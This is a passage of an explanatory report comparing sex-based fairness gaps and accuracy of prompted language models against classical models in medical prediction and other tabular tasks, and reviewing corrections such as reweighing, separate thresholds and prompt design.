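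Weak prediction could explain much of GPT-4's advantage, because random errors shrink the gaps between groups. If the scores follow bell curves, GPT-4's true-positive rate could exceed its false-positive rate by at most about 0.18 for discharge and 0.15 for intensive care, compared with 0.53 and 0.62 for CatBoost. Random errors alone could therefore shrink CatBoost's gaps to about a third of their size for discharge and a quarter for intensive care. GPT-4's gaps would have to be even smaller than that to suggest that it was fairer for some other reason, and the published totals don't allow this check for sex.

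GPT-3.5 also doesn't fit this explanation. Without examples, it was the weakest predictor on both tasks, so it should have had the smallest gaps, but it didn't. Weak prediction shrinks gaps only when the errors are unrelated to the group. A model can be close to chance at predicting who needs intensive care and still flag one group more often than another, for instance because it associates old age with emergencies.

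It is unclear whether the models were given the patients' sex. The article's lists of predictors include race and age but not sex, yet a separate privacy experiment removed sex from the data, which implies that it was there. In that experiment, removing all demographic details left CatBoost's AUROC almost unchanged. The AUROC of GPT-4 prompted with examples fell from 0.610 to 0.530 on the intensive care task, so it may have relied on those details more heavily, though its score on the discharge task fell only slightly.

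Brown and colleagues contradict themselves about whether GPT-3.5 or CatBoost was fairer by sex on the intensive care data. In their results, they write that GPT-3.5 was fairer only for groups defined by sex, but in their discussion, they write that CatBoost was fairer for age and gender. They also cite an earlier comparison in which classical models were fairer than GPT-3.5 on two of three datasets.

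Brown and colleagues are cautious about recommending GPT-4. They note that making a model fairer usually means improving its predictions for the group it predicts badly, whereas the language models seemed to predict worse for everyone. They conclude that apparent fairness may not justify using a model that performs so poorly, and that the link between fairness and performance needs further research.

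### Girls and boys in Bangladesh

Kabir and Haque (2026), in *Can Zero-Shot LLMs Predict Child Malnutrition?*, tested GPT-4o-mini on a far larger number of affected girls. They used surveys of children under five from 2007 to 2022 and asked the model to predict which children were stunted, meaning much too short for their age by World Health Organization standards. The labels come from measuring the children, so doctors' missed diagnoses cannot hide a gap as they can in hospital records.

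Kabir and Haque gave GPT-4o-mini a list of facts about each child and family, including the parents' education, the household's wealth and the child's sex, and asked it to answer 0 or 1. They compared it with a random forest, which they tested by cross-validation.

| | Random forest | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.685 | 0.632 |
| Sensitivity (share of stunted children flagged) | 23.4% | 77.5% |
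| Specificity (share of other children cleared) | 90.7% | 38.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 57.0% | 58.0% |
| Stunted children missed, of 5,623 | about 4,310 | about 1,270 |
| Other children flagged, of 11,483 | about 1,070 | about 7,050 |

The forest missed more than three times as many stunted children as GPT-4o-mini, but mostly because of its threshold. Its higher AUROC means that it ranked the children better. If its scores follow a bell curve, a threshold low enough to find 77.5% of stunted children would flag about 53% of the others, compared with 61% for GPT-4o-mini, a difference of more than 900 false alarms.

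Only GPT-4o-mini has separate results for girls and boys. The table combines its published error rates with the number of stunted children of each sex.

| GPT-4o-mini | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Stunted | 3,014 of 8,915 (34%) | 2,609 of 8,191 (32%) |
| Stunted children missed | 23.3% | 21.7% |
| Other children flagged | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| All children flagged | 66.0% | 67.4% |
| AUROC | 0.631 | 0.633 |

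The gap in missed cases is 1.6 percentage points in girls' favour, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. The gap in false alarms is 1.7 points in boys' favour, with a margin of about 1.8. The true margins are somewhat wider because children from the same family or village tend to be alike. Even so, a gap of more than 5 points between girls and boys is unlikely, and none of the smaller tests can provide evidence this strong.

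Kabir and Haque do not report the random forest's errors by sex, so their results don't show that GPT-4o-mini narrowed a gap. Those errors can't be worked out from the forest's overall figures either. It found about 1,320 stunted children, who could have been evenly split between boys and girls or mostly boys.

Wealth probably explains why GPT-4o-mini treated girls and boys so similarly. It flagged every child in the poorest group, so it missed no stunted children there. In the richest group, it flagged only about a fifth of children and missed 75% of those who were stunted. Girls and boys are born into poor families about equally often, so a model that relies mainly on wealth will flag them at similar rates.

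Simply flagging every child in the two poorest of the five wealth groups would match GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy of 58%, finding 51% of stunted children and clearing 65% of the others. This rule would probably have almost no gap between girls and boys either. When Kabir and Haque removed the wealth field from the prompts for the poorest children, GPT-4o-mini still flagged about 95% of them, presumably because other details also suggested poverty.

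How often the model flagged children also varied with the survey year. Sensitivity was 48% for children surveyed in 2007 and 84% for those surveyed in 2011, while balanced accuracy stayed between 56% and 59%. The 2007 sample had only 219 children, but the change is too large to be due to chance. A gap measured in one population may therefore not carry over to another, even with the same model and prompt.

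### Gender gaps in predicting diabetes from notes

*Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports gender gaps for both a prompted language model and a conventionally trained model. The models predicted from doctors' notes whether a patient would later be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. The tests covered 712 patients from a private hospital dataset and 291 from MIMIC-IV.

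The trained model of most interest is a graph neural network. For each note, a program extracts medical events, such as a symptom or a prescription, and links them in the order they happened. The network then learns which sequences of events tend to precede diabetes. Like random forests and gradient boosting, it learns from labelled data on local patients. Chaturvedi and colleagues did not give the network the patients' gender as a separate input, but they included gender, age and race in the language models' prompts.

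About half of the test patients of each gender later had diabetes, because the researchers matched patients with and without it. The parity-gap formula for balanced test sets then gives

false-positive gap = 2 × parity gap − true-positive gap

The table gives women's rates minus men's, in percentage points. The calculated false-positive gaps could be off by one or two points because the published gaps are rounded.

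| Model | Private hospital: AUROC | True-positive gap | False-positive gap | MIMIC-IV: AUROC | True-positive gap | False-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network, trained | 0.72 | 0 | −8 | 0.67 | +12 | −10 |
| Older neural network, trained | 0.68 | 0 | −4 | 0.63 | +20 | −12 |
| Llama 1B, trained | 0.65 | +6 | 0 | 0.64 | +19 | −15 |
| Llama 8B, prompted | 0.58 | +5 | +5 | 0.54 | −4 | +2 |
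| Llama 8B, prompted, with a trained checker | 0.58 | +6 | 0 | 0.53 | −10 | +18 |

The prompted Llama 8B had smaller gender gaps in equalised odds than the graph network in both datasets, at 5 points against 8 and 4 against 12. Its gap in missed disease alone was larger in the private hospital and smaller in MIMIC-IV. But it separated patients with and without future diabetes only about 40% as well as the graph network, measured by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Its equalised odds gaps were 63% and 33% as large as the graph network's, so weaker prediction could account for most or all of the improvement.

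In MIMIC-IV, all three models trained on the records, including the small Llama model, had large gaps in women's favour. This supports the idea that local training creates the gap, rather than anything particular to older kinds of model. But the trained models were also more accurate, so training and accuracy are again hard to separate as explanations. The private hospital data also do not show the same pattern.

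In the last row, a second Llama model, trained on data from local patients, assessed which of the first model's answers were reliable. In MIMIC-IV, this combination found fewer of the women with diabetes and wrongly flagged more of the women without it. These errors largely cancelled out in the parity gap, which was only 4 points.

Much of each difference could be due to chance. The MIMIC-IV test included 147 people with diabetes, fewer than 74 of whom were women, and the margin of error for the graph network's 12-point gap is at least 16 points. In the private hospital, where women were the majority, at least 178 women had diabetes, and the margin of error for a gap in disease detection is about 10 points.

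Stating gender in the prompt also had no consistent effect. Without demographic details in the prompt, Llama 8B's gender gap in true-positive rate shrank from 5 points to 2 in the private hospital's data but grew from 4 to 7 in MIMIC-IV. When Chaturvedi and colleagues gave the model only a person's gender and no medical evidence, its explanations contradicted one another, with "women are at lower risk than men" in one and "men are generally at lower risk than women" in another.

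Chaturvedi and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on MIMIC-IV but did not report gender gaps for them. GPT-4o identified 23% of the people who later had diabetes and DeepSeek-V3 identified 18%, fewer than Llama 8B's 27%.

### Newer models predict better

GPT-4 did poorly in the hospital study, but prompted language models can now do better. In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu and colleagues tested 15 language models, including GPT-5, on predicting deaths and readmissions. GPT-5 predicted hospital deaths from tables of measurements in MIMIC-IV with an AUROC of 0.81, and GPT-4o reached 0.86 with a detailed prompt. An earlier version of the paper gives AUROCs of 0.71 for CatBoost, 0.67 for a random forest and 0.65 for XGBoost, all trained on 8,750 patients.

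This would be a good place to compare gender gaps, because weaker prediction cannot explain a smaller gap in a language model that predicts better than the random forest. However, the tree models may have performed below their potential. Neural networks designed for sequences of measurements scored 0.92 or more on the same patients, so the records contained information that CatBoost and the random forest did not use. On COVID-19 patients from a hospital in Wuhan, CatBoost and the random forest both scored 0.99 and GPT-4o scored 0.97.

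Language models did especially well with text. Given only notes from the first 24 hours in hospital, DeepSeek-R1 predicted deaths with an AUROC of 0.91 and GPT-5 with 0.90, compared with 0.88 for GatorTron, a smaller language model trained for the task. The scores of almost 0.98 from discharge summaries are less meaningful because doctors write those summaries after the outcome, and removing words such as "deceased" may not remove every clue.

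Zhu and colleagues compared selection rates and true-positive rates by gender, age and race, and found that the best zero-shot models were generally fairer. Conventional models trained on all the data sometimes amplified biases, particularly for age and gender. Further training occasionally made language models less fair too, similar to the MIMIC-IV results for diabetes. Better prompts often improved both accuracy and fairness, which is hard to explain if small fairness gaps come only from weak prediction.

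Those statements summarise figures in a supplement. The MIMIC-IV tests are too small to support a firm conclusion about missed deaths, because they covered 200 patients, of whom 17 died. If eight of those 17 were women, missing one more would lower the women's true-positive rate by 12.5 percentage points. The readmission test is somewhat better, with 53 positive cases, but perhaps only 25 of those are women.

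In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an even newer model, GPT-5.3 Instant. In March 2026, they gave it the records of 435 intensive-care patients with bleeding in the brain, 86 of whom died in hospital. XGBoost predicted the deaths with an AUROC of 0.913, while GPT-5.3 reached between 0.861 and 0.874, depending on the prompt. GPT-5.3 was still behind, but by much less than GPT-4 had been on its tasks.

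Kuo and colleagues also show how much a comparison can depend on the threshold. The counts below follow from their published rates. In the lower two rows, each model's threshold makes its sensitivity and specificity about equal.

| Model and threshold | Deaths missed, of 86 | Survivors flagged, of 349 |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, 0.5 | 36 | 17 |
| GPT-5.3, no examples, 0.5 | 3 | 154 |
| XGBoost, 0.16 | 15 | 60 |
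| GPT-5.3, no examples, 0.86 | 21 | 84 |

At a threshold of 0.5, GPT-5.3 missed so few deaths that the gap in missed deaths between men and women could not have been large, so a gender comparison could easily have favoured it. At the other thresholds, GPT-5.3 missed more deaths and raised more false alarms than XGBoost, so any advantage might have disappeared.

Kuo and colleagues did not report results by sex, and sex was not among the 18 measurements the models received. A gap could still exist, because the measurements may predict death less well in one sex. Kuo and colleagues already have both models' predicted risk for every patient, so they would only need to sort those predictions by sex to find out. The accuracy and gaps measured in these studies may not apply to language models released since March 2026.

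### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the classical or trained model first. Gaps are equalised odds gaps in percentage points. The heart disease and diabetes gaps are reconstructed from other published figures. The heart disease row shows GPT-3.5's results with the prompt that included random forest hints. "Ill women" means women or girls in the language model's test who had the outcome.

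| Study and outcome | Models | AUROC, unless marked | Gap between the sexes | Ill women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazary and colleagues, heart disease | XGBoost; GPT-3.5 | 90%; 62% (accuracy) | 6; 7 | 2 |
| Brown and colleagues, discharge | CatBoost; GPT-4 | 0.85; 0.63 | smaller for GPT-4, size not in the article | not an illness |
| Brown and colleagues, intensive care | CatBoost; GPT-4 | 0.89; 0.60 | smaller for GPT-4, size not in the article | perhaps 50 |
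| Kabir and Haque, stunting | random forest; GPT-4o-mini | 0.69; 0.63 | not reported; 1.7 | 2,609 |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues, diabetes, private hospital | graph network; Llama 8B | 0.72; 0.58 | 8; 5 | at least 178 |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues, diabetes, MIMIC-IV | graph network; Llama 8B | 0.67; 0.54 | 12; 4 | fewer than 74 |
| Zhu and colleagues, hospital deaths, MIMIC-IV | CatBoost; GPT-5 | 0.71; 0.81 | described only in words in the article | at most 17 |
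| Kuo and colleagues, deaths after brain haemorrhage | XGBoost; GPT-5.3 | 0.91; 0.87 | not reported | not reported |

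## Can training, prompting or different thresholds close the gap?

Developers can nearly close the gap in missed disease between women and men in a classical model, usually by flagging women at a lower predicted risk than men. This causes more false alarms, and sometimes more missed cases among men. Changing the prompt can also shrink a language model's gap, but the effects vary between models and datasets, and most of the experiments involve predicting income or credit, not disease.

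### Three ways to correct a classical model

Developers can change the training data, the training itself or the decisions that follow from the finished model's predictions. The standard way to change the data is reweighing, which makes some patients count more than others. Each combination of sex and diagnosis gets the weight

weight = number of patients expected if sex and diagnosis were unrelated / actual number

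In the screening example, 300 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women are ill, or a fifth of all patients. If illness were equally common in both sexes, 200 women would be ill, so each of the 100 ill women counts twice.

| | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill men | 300 | 200 | 0.67 |
| Healthy men | 700 | 800 | 1.14 |
| Ill women | 100 | 200 | 2.00 |
| Healthy women | 900 | 800 | 0.89 |

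A decision tree then uses weighted counts. A leaf with two ill women and eight healthy ones normally gives a risk of 0.20. With the weights, the ill women count as 4 and the healthy women as 7.1, so the risk becomes 0.36. In a leaf with two ill men and eight healthy ones, the risk drops from 0.20 to 0.13. The model now flags more women and fewer men at the same threshold, but its predicted risks no longer match how often either sex is ill.

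A fairness constraint changes the training. Normally the algorithm looks for the smallest prediction error, but with a constraint it minimises

total = prediction error + k × gap between women and men

where k sets how much the gap counts. Suppose one version of a model is wrong about 20% of patients and has a gap of 10 percentage points, while another is wrong about 22% and has a gap of 2 points. If k is 0.1, the totals are 0.210 and 0.222, so the first version wins. If k is 0.5, they are 0.25 and 0.23, and the second wins. With tree models, developers often train many versions on differently weighted data and choose the one with the best balance.

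The penalty can narrow the gap it targets while widening another. Li and colleagues tested adversarial training, in which a second model learns to predict people's sex from the first model's predictions, and the first learns to make this harder. On American income data, this reduced the demographic parity gap from 18 points to 5 but widened the equal opportunity gap from 10 to 22.

A developer can set separate thresholds for women and men without changing the trained model. The developer applies the model to patients it has not seen and chooses a target, such as detecting 85% of ill people. If 200 of the women are ill, the developer ranks these 200 from highest to lowest predicted risk and sets the women's threshold at the risk of the 170th. The developer sets the men's threshold the same way, then tests both thresholds on another set of patients. This method requires a risk score, each patient's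 sex and enough ill women to set their threshold reliably.

### Heart attacks in an American health survey

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared these corrections on 442,067 people from a 2022 telephone survey. The models had to identify the 5.7% who said they had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack. The main tests left out two inputs that partly reveal the answer: an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary disease, and a chest scan.

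The study used XGBoost and a "glass-box" model, a form of boosting that adds up a separate curve for each input and for selected pairs of inputs. People can see how sex affects the glass-box model's predictions and edit that effect. Both models had an AUROC of 0.843.

The glass-box model detected 89.0% of heart attacks in men but only 75.4% in women, using one threshold for everyone that was set to detect about 85% overall. XGBoost had almost the same gap, so the data and the shared threshold probably explain it more than the type of model does. The table gives absolute gaps averaged over five random splits of the data.

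| Model and correction | True-positive gap | False-positive gap | Predictive-value gap | Healthy people cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, one threshold | 0.127 | 0.143 | 0.038 | 67.9% |
| XGBoost, separate thresholds | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.070 | 66.4% |
| Glass-box, one threshold | 0.128 | 0.141 | 0.038 | 67.9% |
| Glass-box, separate thresholds | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.070 | 66.3% |
| Glass-box, reweighing | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.069 | 66.2% |
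| Glass-box, effect of sex halved | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.062 | 67.0% |
| Glass-box, effect of sex deleted | 0.043 | 0.064 | 0.083 | 64.8% |

Using separate thresholds for women and men almost eliminated XGBoost's gap in detected heart attacks, but caused about 15 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy people. It also nearly doubled the gap in positive predictive value, as expected when a disease is more common in one sex. Only about 13% of the people flagged had ever had a heart attack, so a 7-point difference between women and men is large.

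Bin Tareaf and colleagues kept overall detection at about 85%, so the women's rate rose by roughly 10 points and the men's fell by about 4. A clinic could instead leave the men's threshold alone and lower only the women's until it detected 89% of heart attacks in both sexes. No man would lose a correct result, but more healthy women would have unnecessary tests.

Closing the gap between the sexes required a smaller trade-off than closing the gap between age groups. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each age group in the glass-box model, the largest difference in detection between those groups fell from 60 points to 7, but the share of healthy people correctly cleared dropped from 68% to 56%.

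The survey counts only heart attacks that a doctor diagnosed and the patient survived, so label bias could still hide a gap. The single thresholds chosen on the 2022 data still detected about 86% of heart attacks in the 2023 survey, but Bin Tareaf and colleagues do not report whether the separate thresholds kept the sexes equal that year.

### What happens when a model no longer uses sex?

Deleting sex from the glass-box model's inputs reduced the gap in detection from 12.8 points to 4.3, or by about two-thirds. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to proxies, which are other inputs that carry information about a person's sex. They also conclude that proxies account for most of the disparity, which is hard to reconcile with so large a reduction.

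The deletion seems to have overshot, leaving a model that missed more men than women. The published gaps don't show which sex had the higher rate, so this has to be inferred from the other figures. Halving the effect of sex reduced the gap by 8.7 points, from 12.8 to 4.1. Removing the other half should reduce it by about as much again, to between 4 and 5 points in the opposite direction. The false-positive gap follows the same pattern. The predictive-value gap, which grows as the model flags more women and fewer men, also suggests an overshoot. It was 6.2 points with the effect halved, 7.0 with nearly equal error rates and 8.3 after the deletion.

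A reversal makes sense if men have more heart attacks than women who give the same answers about age, smoking and health. A model that does not use sex predicts the same risk for both, which is too high for the women and too low for the men.

Proxies could matter more in a model trained without the sex column. Height and weight were among the survey's inputs, and a person 1.85 metres tall is probably a man. Without the sex column, XGBoost could give tall people some of the extra risk it would otherwise have given men. The glass-box model learned its height curve with sex as an input, so it was less likely to use height as a substitute. Deleting every proxy would not be a good solution either, because weight, smoking and other illnesses also help to predict heart disease.

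### The case for and against separate thresholds

The main objection to separate thresholds is that they treat two patients with the same predicted risk differently because of their sex. In the earlier example of a calibrated model with risks of 0.6 and 0.1, detecting 80% of ill women would mean testing 600 women with a 10% risk, while men with the same risk were not tested. If a 10% risk justifies testing a woman, it should also justify testing a man. If it does not, 540 healthy women would have an unjustified test to equalize detection rates between the sexes.

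One reply is that the same predicted risk may not mean the same thing in both sexes. This is the reasoning behind separate troponin limits. In the same way, if a model learned from records in which many women's heart attacks are missing, a woman with a predicted risk of 5% might have a true risk of 7%. A lower threshold for women would then treat patients with equal true risks equally. But this reply needs evidence that the model underestimates women's risk. A gap between the sexes in missed disease is not enough, because even a perfectly calibrated model can have one.

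A second reply is that a screening programme should benefit both sexes equally, even if the risks are correct. In the survey, a single threshold missed a quarter of the women's heart attacks and a ninth of the men's. Someone who values equal detection for its own sake may accept more false alarms among women to achieve it, which is a value judgement.

The same objection applies to reweighing. It raises women's predicted risks instead of lowering their threshold, and in the survey it produced almost the same error rates as a lower threshold. The two methods can be mathematically identical. If a model adds 0.4 to every woman's score before converting it into a risk, keeping the threshold at 0.5 has the same effect as lowering the women's threshold to 0.40 without changing the scores.

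A hospital that objects to any distinction by sex can instead lower the threshold for everyone and accept more false alarms in both sexes. It also avoids having to decide which sex's threshold to use for transgender and intersex patients when the record has only a male/female field.

### Examples, flipped labels and hidden demographics in prompts

Developers who use a commercial language model usually cannot change its training data, but they can choose the examples in the prompt. Li and colleagues tested the effect of these examples on GPT-4o-mini with three standard fairness datasets, which record whether Americans earned more than $50,000, whether defendants reoffended and whether customers repaid their credit. Each prompt had either no examples or 16. In the balanced set, half of the examples described women and half had the favourable answer. In the flipped set, the researchers changed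 some answers to weaken the link between sex and outcome, for instance by labelling a low-income woman as high-income. Gaps are equal opportunity gaps between women and men, in percentage points.

| Examples in the prompt | Income: accuracy | Income: gap | Reoffending: accuracy | Reoffending: gap | Credit: accuracy | Credit: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 17.9 | 64% | 14.9 | 78% | 19.4 |
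| Random | 78% | 7.9 | 59% | 19.6 | 64% | 2.8 |
| Balanced | 78% | 9.6 | 64% | 2.6 | 71% | 3.3 |
| Some labels flipped | 70% | 15.5 | 52% | 24.3 | 67% | 3.9 |

Balanced examples worked very well for predicting reoffending, but no better than random ones for predicting income. On the credit data, any set of examples nearly closed the gap, but accuracy fell by 7 to 14 points.

Flipped labels had looked more promising in an earlier experiment with GPT-3.5. In *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023) found an equal opportunity gap of 48.3 points on the income data when the prompt had no examples. The gap fell to 3.7 points with 50 flipped-label examples, but accuracy also dropped significantly. Wrong labels in the prompt push the model towards guessing, which shrinks gaps by itself. In a diagnostic prompt, flipping labels would mean labelling some healthy patients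 as ill and some ill patients as healthy, which is unlikely to help the model recognise a disease.

Hiding sex from GPT-3.5 reduced the same gap from 48.3 points to 27.3. Some of the gap may have remained partly because the income data also include each person's family relationship, and values such as "Wife" reveal the person's sex.

Adding demographic details to prompts has had mixed results in medical experiments. *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare* used GPT-4 and Claude 3 to predict from hospital notes whether patients would die within a year. The added details narrowed GPT-4's parity gap from 5.1 points to 2.7 but widened its equal opportunity gap from 4.6 to 5.3.

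That study treated "low risk" as the positive answer, so its equal opportunity gap covers only survivors. The gap in missed deaths can be estimated because about half of the test patients of each sex died. Without demographic details, GPT-4 missed deaths about 6 points more often in men than in women. With those details, the difference almost vanished. Claude went from missing deaths about 13 points more often in men to missing them about 10 points more often in women, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 51%. The test had 500 patients, with roughly 125 deaths in each sex, so each of these gaps has a margin of error of around 10 points.

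### Prompts designed for demographic parity

In a 2025 conference paper, *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova and colleagues tested more elaborate methods on income, credit and public health insurance data.

The first method has a language model write a fairness instruction, such as to give women and men the positive answer equally often. The model then receives the resulting selection rates and rewrites the instruction, repeating this for 100 rounds. The second method adjusts the numbers that represent the first 50 tokens of the prompt inside the model, using a penalty on the parity gap. It requires access to the model's internals, which commercial systems rarely allow.

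For the third method, the researchers select examples of people who resemble the patient and are of the same sex. They vary the share of positive examples by sex, so a woman's prompt might contain 90% and a man's 30%. In the last method, they ask the model to check its own answers for a batch of 40 people and change some borderline ones if the selection rates for women and men differ by more than 15 percentage points.

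The table shows some of the results for income. Both fairness measures are ratios between the sexes, so 1 means equality.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Demographic parity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary prompt | 77% | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B, optimised instruction | 77% | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary prompt | 83% | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B, chosen examples | 80% | 0.93 | 0.68 |
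| Claude Sonnet, ordinary prompt | 79% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet, self-correction | 73% | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The methods usually did what they were designed to do, often with little loss of accuracy, but equalised odds sometimes got worse. On a newer set of income data, chosen examples raised Mistral's parity ratio from 0.86 to 0.99 and kept its accuracy at 76%, but its equalised odds ratio fell from 0.89 to 0.59. For a disease that is more common in one sex, a prompt optimised for parity could likewise widen the gap in missed cases.

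The results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Cherepanova and colleagues chose the best prompts using parity measured on the test set. Their comparison with CatBoost is also weak evidence about ordinary classical models, since they trained CatBoost on only 50 people. They point out that changing answers to equalise groups does not guarantee that similar people receive similar predictions. The same applies to giving women more positive examples than men, which works like a rough separate threshold for each sex.

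### Similar past cases in intensive care

The most relevant medical experiment adds a past mistake to the prompt. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (December 2025), Zhang, Long and colleagues had the open model Qwen3-32B predict which intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV would die in hospital. The test covered 13,546 patients, 1,965 of whom died.

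The researchers first ran the model on training patients and collected about 400 of its errors, with two false alarms for every missed death. They also had GPT-4 compare versions of a case that differed in only one demographic detail, and marked the case as possibly biased if the prediction changed substantially. For each new patient, a program looks for past errors in patients of similar age, race and sex, then compares their measurements with the new patient's. If one of these past patients is similar enough, the prompt includes that patient's details and true outcome. About 30% of new patients have no suitable match and get the standard prompt.

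| Prompt | AUROC | Deaths missed in men | Deaths missed in women | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.806 | 30.6% | 22.3% | 8.3 |
| Instruction not to use age, sex or ethnicity | 0.791 | 33.6% | 26.7% | 7.0 |
| The same instruction with step-by-step reasoning | 0.785 | 24.2% | 20.7% | 3.5 |
| Similar past case | 0.873 | 25.9% | 25.6% | 0.3 |

Case-based prompting nearly closed the gap and greatly improved the model's ranking of patients, so weaker prediction cannot explain the smaller gap. Its AUROC was close to that of XGBoost trained on the same records (0.866). However, the model had originally missed more deaths in men, and the gap closed partly because it now missed more deaths in women than before. Assuming deaths were divided between the sexes in the same proportion as patients, it missed about 50 fewer deaths in men and 30 more in women. Telling the model to ignore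 demographics reduced the gap slightly but increased missed deaths in both sexes.

The published figures also conflict. Case-based prompting reportedly missed 15% of deaths overall but about 26% in both men and women, even though an overall rate has to lie between the rates for the two sexes. The step-by-step prompt reportedly missed 37% overall but less than 25% in each sex. The rates by sex may come from a different threshold. Zhang and colleagues give no rates by sex for XGBoost, so it is unclear whether the language model ended up with a smaller gap than XGBoost.

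### Why a yes-or-no answer cannot be re-thresholded

Setting separate thresholds requires a score that ranks patients by risk. Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 choose between two answers, which produced no such score, so a developer could not tell which of the people the model rejected had come closest to being accepted.

Suppose a language model flags 80% of ill men, 60% of ill women and 20% of healthy people of each sex. If the model answers only "yes" or "no", a developer can raise the women's detection rate only by changing some of their "no" answers to "yes" at random. Changing half of them would catch half of the 40% of ill women the model missed, raising detection to 80%. It would also flag half of the healthy women the model had correctly cleared, raising their false-positive rate from 20% to 60%. If the model instead gave a risk score of the same quality, with bell-shaped distributions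 among ill and healthy women, lowering the women's threshold would reach 80% detection with a false-positive rate of about 40%.

Developers can avoid this problem if they get a usable score from token probabilities, stated probabilities or repeated answers. Otherwise, they can rewrite the prompt to make the model more or less likely to answer "yes", but they cannot know in advance how much the error rates will change.

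### Prompted models against corrected classical models

In one of the first direct comparisons, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 had larger fairness gaps than a random forest and a small neural network on the income and reoffending data, even with 50 examples in the prompt. On the credit data, its gaps were close to zero, but only because it rated almost everyone a good risk, and its predictions were right about half the time.

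In April 2026, Li and colleagues published a larger comparison of eight corrections for classical models and eight prompting methods for GPT-4o-mini. The classical models were logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network. Averaged over six tests of bias by sex, race or age, their gaps were smaller than GPT-4o-mini's by 48% for demographic parity, 52% for average absolute odds and 60% for equal opportunity. The classical models were also more accurate.

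These data concern income, crime and credit, not medical diagnosis. Neither comparison includes gradient boosting. The averages also exaggerate the classical models' advantage in fairness between women and men, because nearly three-quarters of their equal opportunity advantage comes from the comparison by race in the reoffending data. In the three tests by sex, the classical models' equal opportunity gaps were about 31% smaller on average. The table shows these tests, with accuracy in brackets.

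| Equal opportunity gap by sex, in points | Income | Reoffending | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical models, uncorrected | 9.6 (85%) | 22.1 (65%) | 1.1 (81%) |
| Classical models, average of eight corrections | 9.3 (83%) | 9.2 (64%) | 0.7 (81%) |
| GPT-4o-mini, average of eight prompting methods | 10.3 (79%) | 13.1 (61%) | 4.6 (67%) |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned, uncorrected | 5.5 (87%) | 19.9 (68%) | 0.6 (82%) |

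Averaging over eight methods can also obscure a good result from one of them. On the income data, a prompt with examples chosen by an automated search had a gap of 2.8 points, the same as the best classical correction. The prompted model was 82% accurate, compared with 85% for the classical models. But if a quarter of the people had high incomes, the published figures imply that it identified only about 36% of them, while the classical models identified about 56%.

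Testing GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not change the overall result on the income data. Their average equal opportunity gap by sex was 14.4 points, larger than GPT-4o-mini's.

Li and colleagues attribute the favourable results of earlier language-model studies to test sets with equal numbers from each combination of group and outcome. When they instead sampled people in their natural proportions, the average parity gap by sex on the income data rose from 7.4 to 16.2 points. The equal opportunity gap, which is the difference in true-positive rates, barely changed (9.3 to 8.9 points), as expected if balancing a test set mainly hides differences in prevalence. Balanced test sets can therefore explain small parity gaps between women and men, but these results are not evidence that balancing explains small gaps in true-positive rates.

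Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining difference. Unlike prompting, it adjusts a language model's weights using the full training data, so the model can learn patterns specific to that data, including its biases. After Li and colleagues corrected the income data and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on it, the model had a gap of 3.1 points and an accuracy of 87%. Across all the tests, fine-tuned models were significantly more accurate than corrected classical models in 37.5% of comparisons, but never significantly fairer. Fine-tuning cost an average of $8.32 and took about an hour for each task and method.

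Adding written notes to a model's input may reduce a fairness gap that fine-tuning has widened. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) tested predictions of which homeless people would find housing. Fine-tuning a Llama model raised accuracy from 23% to 70%, but the average equal opportunity gap by race and gender grew from 1.2 to 7.1 points. Adding summaries of outreach workers' notes reduced the gap to 2.1 points and left accuracy almost unchanged at 69%. A random forest without the notes had an accuracy of 61% and a gap of 7.1 points. The test set contained only about 70 people, so the result is at best a reason to try the same approach with doctors' notes.

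### Tabular foundation models as a third option

A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on many tables, many of them artificial. It takes the records of labelled patients and a new patient and makes a prediction without further training. This is much like few-shot prompting, but the input is numbers and categories instead of sentences. In the heart attack survey, the tabular foundation model TabICL had an AUROC of 0.844, almost the same as XGBoost's. It took 19 minutes to assess 88,413 people, while the glass-box model took a tenth of a second.

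In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) built fairness into the pretraining. They chose one column in each artificial table to represent sex. One part of the network was trained to predict that column for each new person, and the rest was trained to remove the information that makes the prediction possible. A hospital using the finished model would mark sex as the sensitive column in its labelled records, but would not need to enter the new patient's sex.

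Across 132 tests, mostly on census data, this method improved fairness by 32% to 75% compared with the strongest ordinary tabular foundation model and lowered accuracy by 2% to 11%. It may suit decisions about income better than diagnosis, because a model that removes all information about sex could not apply separate troponin limits to women and men.
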